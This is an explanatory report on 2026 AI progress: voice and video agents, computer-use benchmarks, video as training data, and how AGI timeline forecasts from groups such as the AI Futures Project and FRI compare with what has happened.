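Most voice assistants wait until a small program detects that the user has finished speaking. The assistant interrupts if the program responds too early, and the conversation drags if it responds too late. OpenAI's GPT-Live doesn't route sound through such a program, because its voice model can listen and speak at the same time. Uberti and Malkani, who work at OpenAI, explain that the voice model passes harder questions to a frontier model such as GPT-5.5 and keeps talking while it waits. If a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the system prepares a second copy with a shortened record and switches to it without a pause.

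Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that GPT-Live relies on OpenAI's latest text models for these queries, so users who hear one voice are using at least two models. One handles the timing of speech, and another does most of the difficult reasoning. This makes GPT-Live a compromise between a single multimodal model and separate tools.

Much of the improvement came from ordinary engineering. Uberti and Malkani say that OpenAI now starts the audio after one round trip of messages instead of six, and has rewritten the software that delivers it. As with chatbot memory, users may notice a big improvement, but it is weak evidence of how fast the underlying models are improving.

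*AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* (Fox, 2026) describes two video agents with faces, Emma and Nora, which Nuance Labs released in November. The company says their response timing overlapped 89% with that of people in recorded conversations, compared with 35% for the next best system. Independent researchers haven't verified this, and response timing doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

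### Whether these skills are keeping pace

Models are less capable at these tasks than at software. On OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24%. Their 50% time horizon for this work must therefore be well under 45 minutes. METR estimated a horizon of nearly 12 hours, more than 16 times as long, for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. Some of the gap may come from how the two groups timed people, since OSWorld 2.0 counts only the time spent operating the computer.

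It is less clear whether the gap is growing. In 2024 the best model completed about 12% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, and by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of a revised version. This fits METR's 2025 finding that time horizons for computer use and for software were growing at a similar rate. Developers can also create plenty of practice for computer-use tasks, because a program can usually check the work by inspecting the final files and accounts. In OSWorld 2.0, only about 12% of the credit depends on an AI judge.

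Progress at combining sound and pictures looks slower. On Lin and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, released about half a year later, scored 57.1%. The best models gain about seven ECI points in that time, which would normally raise a score of 52.5% to about 66% on a test where scores rise as gradually with ECI as they do on WeirdML. But Flash is Google's cheaper line, so the comparison probably understates progress. No public index tracks this ability over several years as the ECI tracks general capability, and two models from one company are too few to establish whether progress is slower.

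### Video in place of missing text

Video could relieve the shortage of new human text for pretraining, at least in quantity. YouTube has long said that people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. At 290 tokens per second of video, a day's uploads come to about 750 billion tokens. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, about as many as 20 days of uploads would provide.

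But a model learns very little from most of those tokens. A minute of video of someone talking at a desk takes up 17,400 tokens, and nearly every frame looks like the one before it. The words are the most useful part for a chatbot, but they account for far fewer tokens. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 12,000 tokens an hour, the transcripts would contain about 12 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Llama 3's training data.

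Video therefore solves the shortage only if its pictures and sounds make a model better at other things. There is some evidence that training on one kind of data can make a model better at handling another. Researchers at Meta reported in 2023 that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on both speech and text did better than comparable models trained on only one of them, although the two kinds of data could also compete for a model's limited capacity. LeCun thinks text alone isn't enough and expects much more from video.

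Lin and colleagues' results are less encouraging on this point. Their training examples improved the model's understanding of video, but an AI model wrote the reasoning in those examples from text descriptions, without seeing the videos. Text was therefore helping a model understand video, not the other way round. A better test would train two models on the same text, add video for only one, and compare them on law or programming questions that contain no pictures. Adding video takes more compute, so the test should include a third model that uses the same extra compute to train on the text again.

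Recordings from cars, robots and office computers may be more valuable than ordinary video because they can show what someone did and what happened next, which could teach a model to predict the results of its actions. But these recordings cover a narrower range of situations than the internet does, and the most useful ones often belong to companies or contain private information. An agent can produce its own recordings by practising on a simulated desktop, but it can't practise in the same way on real patients or customers.

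## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who looked at much the same evidence in 2026 predicted that human-level AI would arrive anywhere from a few years later to the second half of the century. Some disagree about how fast AI will improve. But they also define human-level AI differently, and some attach conditions that are left out when a headline gives only the year.

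### The dates and what they refer to

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its members forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date, by which he thinks an automated coder is as likely as not to exist, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group reported slightly earlier dates and explained that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Companies have since deliberately delayed training and releases, so the dates could turn out too early even if the group is right about the technology.

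The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports that both groups answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May. To meet FRI's definition of AGI, a system must be for sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

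AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a much narrower question, which requires an AI to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. It uses tentative extrapolations to estimate when long research projects will be automated. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher, but Sam Altman has said the company might completely fail to meet it (quoted in HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026).

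| Who | Event | Date | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | As fast as technically possible |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | As fast as technically possible |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
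| 17 Metaculus forecasters | AI alone solves a Millennium Prize problem | December 2035 | Peer-reviewed publication |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 | If this happens before 2100 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | If this happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science |

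FRI's dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under that condition, the experts gave a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 40% and 60%, so their overall median is roughly 2057.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as possible in the years to 2030, and does not commit to a single date. This range summarises the disagreement fairly, but it is too wide to be much help to anyone planning for a particular year.

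### How one future can have two dates

Suppose that in 2028 an AI company has a system that writes all its software better than its engineers do. The company only uses the system internally, and the system is still worse than a good lawyer or editor at their jobs. Kokotajlo's event would have happened, but FRI's would not. Even if the company put the system on sale and it became better than good professionals in every occupation but one, it would still not be AGI by FRI's definition.

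Asking when AI will overtake every occupation, rather than a single one, can push a forecast back by decades. Suppose AI overtakes 500 occupations one after another, on dates that form a bell curve around 2037. If about two-thirds of the dates fall between 2034 and 2040, the first comes in about 2028 and the last in about 2046. Two forecasters who agreed on all 500 dates would still give answers 18 years apart if one was asked about the first occupation, which might well be programming, and the other about the last.

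Answers to the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers surveyed gave a median of 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Answers that depend this much on wording can't be precise estimates.

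Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. HotNews.ro reports that in January the *AI 2027* team expected superintelligence in about 2034. Superintelligence is more demanding than FRI's AGI, yet the team's date was more than a decade earlier, and it has since moved its dates forward.

### What an extrapolation assumes

All the forecasts in the table predate METR's November report on Anthropic and the Riemann proof. Zvi says the METR report persuaded many people to expect fast progress sooner. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

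The answer depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches about 50% in February 2027 and 100% in February 2028. An S-curve that starts at 1% and passes through the same August figure reaches 90% by the end of January 2027. Two data points aren't enough to show which curve is right, or whether the last few tasks will be much harder than the rest.

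The AI Futures Project's August method shows the other assumptions clearly. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and supposes that the amount by which this factor exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Then

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The table shows what happens when one of the other two guesses changes, with the target kept at 20 and the months counted from August 2026.

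| Uplift now | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The low uplift figures come from a developer trial that METR (2026) ran to follow up its earlier finding that AI slowed programmers down. Developers who returned for the new trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no speed-up. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers who valued AI most declined to take part or held back tasks they might have had to do without it. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound for this reason and because the tools date from late 2025.

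Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the settings for all three methods. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

### Test scores that arrived early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

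Later panels made the same mistake. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader commented that the test then had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. A score on so few problems is noisy, but the forecast was still too low.

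The answers to FRI's time-horizon question show where the caution came from. In April the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's old long-run figure, although METR had already published estimates showing much faster recent growth. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on METR's chart before the survey closed. The same panel expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take between two and a half and three and a half years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

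The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was another surprise. In LEAP (2025), FRI's report on its 2025 expert survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If we spread that chance evenly over the years, only about 5% of it falls before the proof appeared. Only 63 of the 277 experts who answered were computer scientists. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, and that Terence Tao suggested in October that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

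The proof doesn't settle the Metaculus question, because Levent Alpöge steered the work and no journal has published it. Unlikely events sometimes surprise even good forecasters, but these panels missed in the same direction on benchmarks, time horizons and the olympiad, which suggests they expected too little progress.

### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* forecast faster progress. In its scenario, which a co-author summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for a slightly stronger version of the automated coder was 2030, so 2027 was never the whole team's best guess.

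In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, the group estimated 70% to 90%. It calculated that progress at a steady 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo thought 60% would bring one in early 2028.

The grade for how much AI speeds up research can mislead. It was only 17% in February, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up, according to a comment published by Second Thoughts. Suppose the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5, while it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the scenario's starting point, only 0.05 of the expected 0.3 has happened, which is 17%. But the actual gain was 0.25, or 83% of the predicted gain, so the scenario was nearly right about the pace even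 though it was wrong about the level.

The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. It had China's government merging the country's AI projects and giving them far more computing power by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The group's largest measured error was about public concern, which a survey showed hardly rising. The scenario was roughly right that the best Chinese models would trail the American ones by six months. It also predicted the spread of coding agents in early 2026 well, and revenue has been higher than it predicted.

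This is a good record for such a detailed story, but it covers the easier predictions. Most of what the scenario predicted for 2025 and 2026 would also follow from existing trends continuing, so people who reject an intelligence explosion could have predicted it too. The scenario's distinctive claim is that progress then becomes much faster because AI does the research.

METR's report provides an early test of that claim. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of at most 1.3 times looks too low beside METR's 1.9. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in early 2027. METR's figure covers overall progress, so comparing the two requires a rough conversion. Infobae reports that METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, so AI alone would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If better algorithms normally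 supply 41% of progress, as the common growth estimates imply, algorithmic progress would be about 2.8 times as fast. That would put the world slightly ahead of the scenario, if Anthropic's test scores reflect its real progress.

Others estimated the gains to individuals' work rather than the pace of a whole company. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey of AI use said that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. In July Kwa (2026) calculated from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents made its researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

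### From test scores to wider effects

A survey about 2025 shows why skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to other predictions. AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected human-level AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
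|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were fairly close on most benchmarks, but revenue was nearly twice as high as they predicted and public concern was less than a third as high. Companies can work directly on raising their benchmark scores. Revenue also depends on prices, competitors and how quickly customers change their habits, while public concern depends on what else is in the news.

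Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated change. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was right about benchmarks but suggested revenue of around $100 billion a year by 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* cites $60 billion as the most generous figure as of March. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become good at many of these tests, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who do much more than spot abnormalities. In FRI's tournament, people who had underestimated AI greatly overestimated how quickly green hydrogen would become cheap and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

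In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He is talking about self-driving cars, which need approval from one city after another. New drugs similarly have to wait for trials.

Short-term accuracy is weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still think AI will take decades to replace most workers, if they think the benchmarks don't measure what those workers do. FRI likewise found almost no relation between accuracy on its first 38 settled questions and views about risks to humanity by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended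 the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

The next batch of questions from that tournament settles in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.
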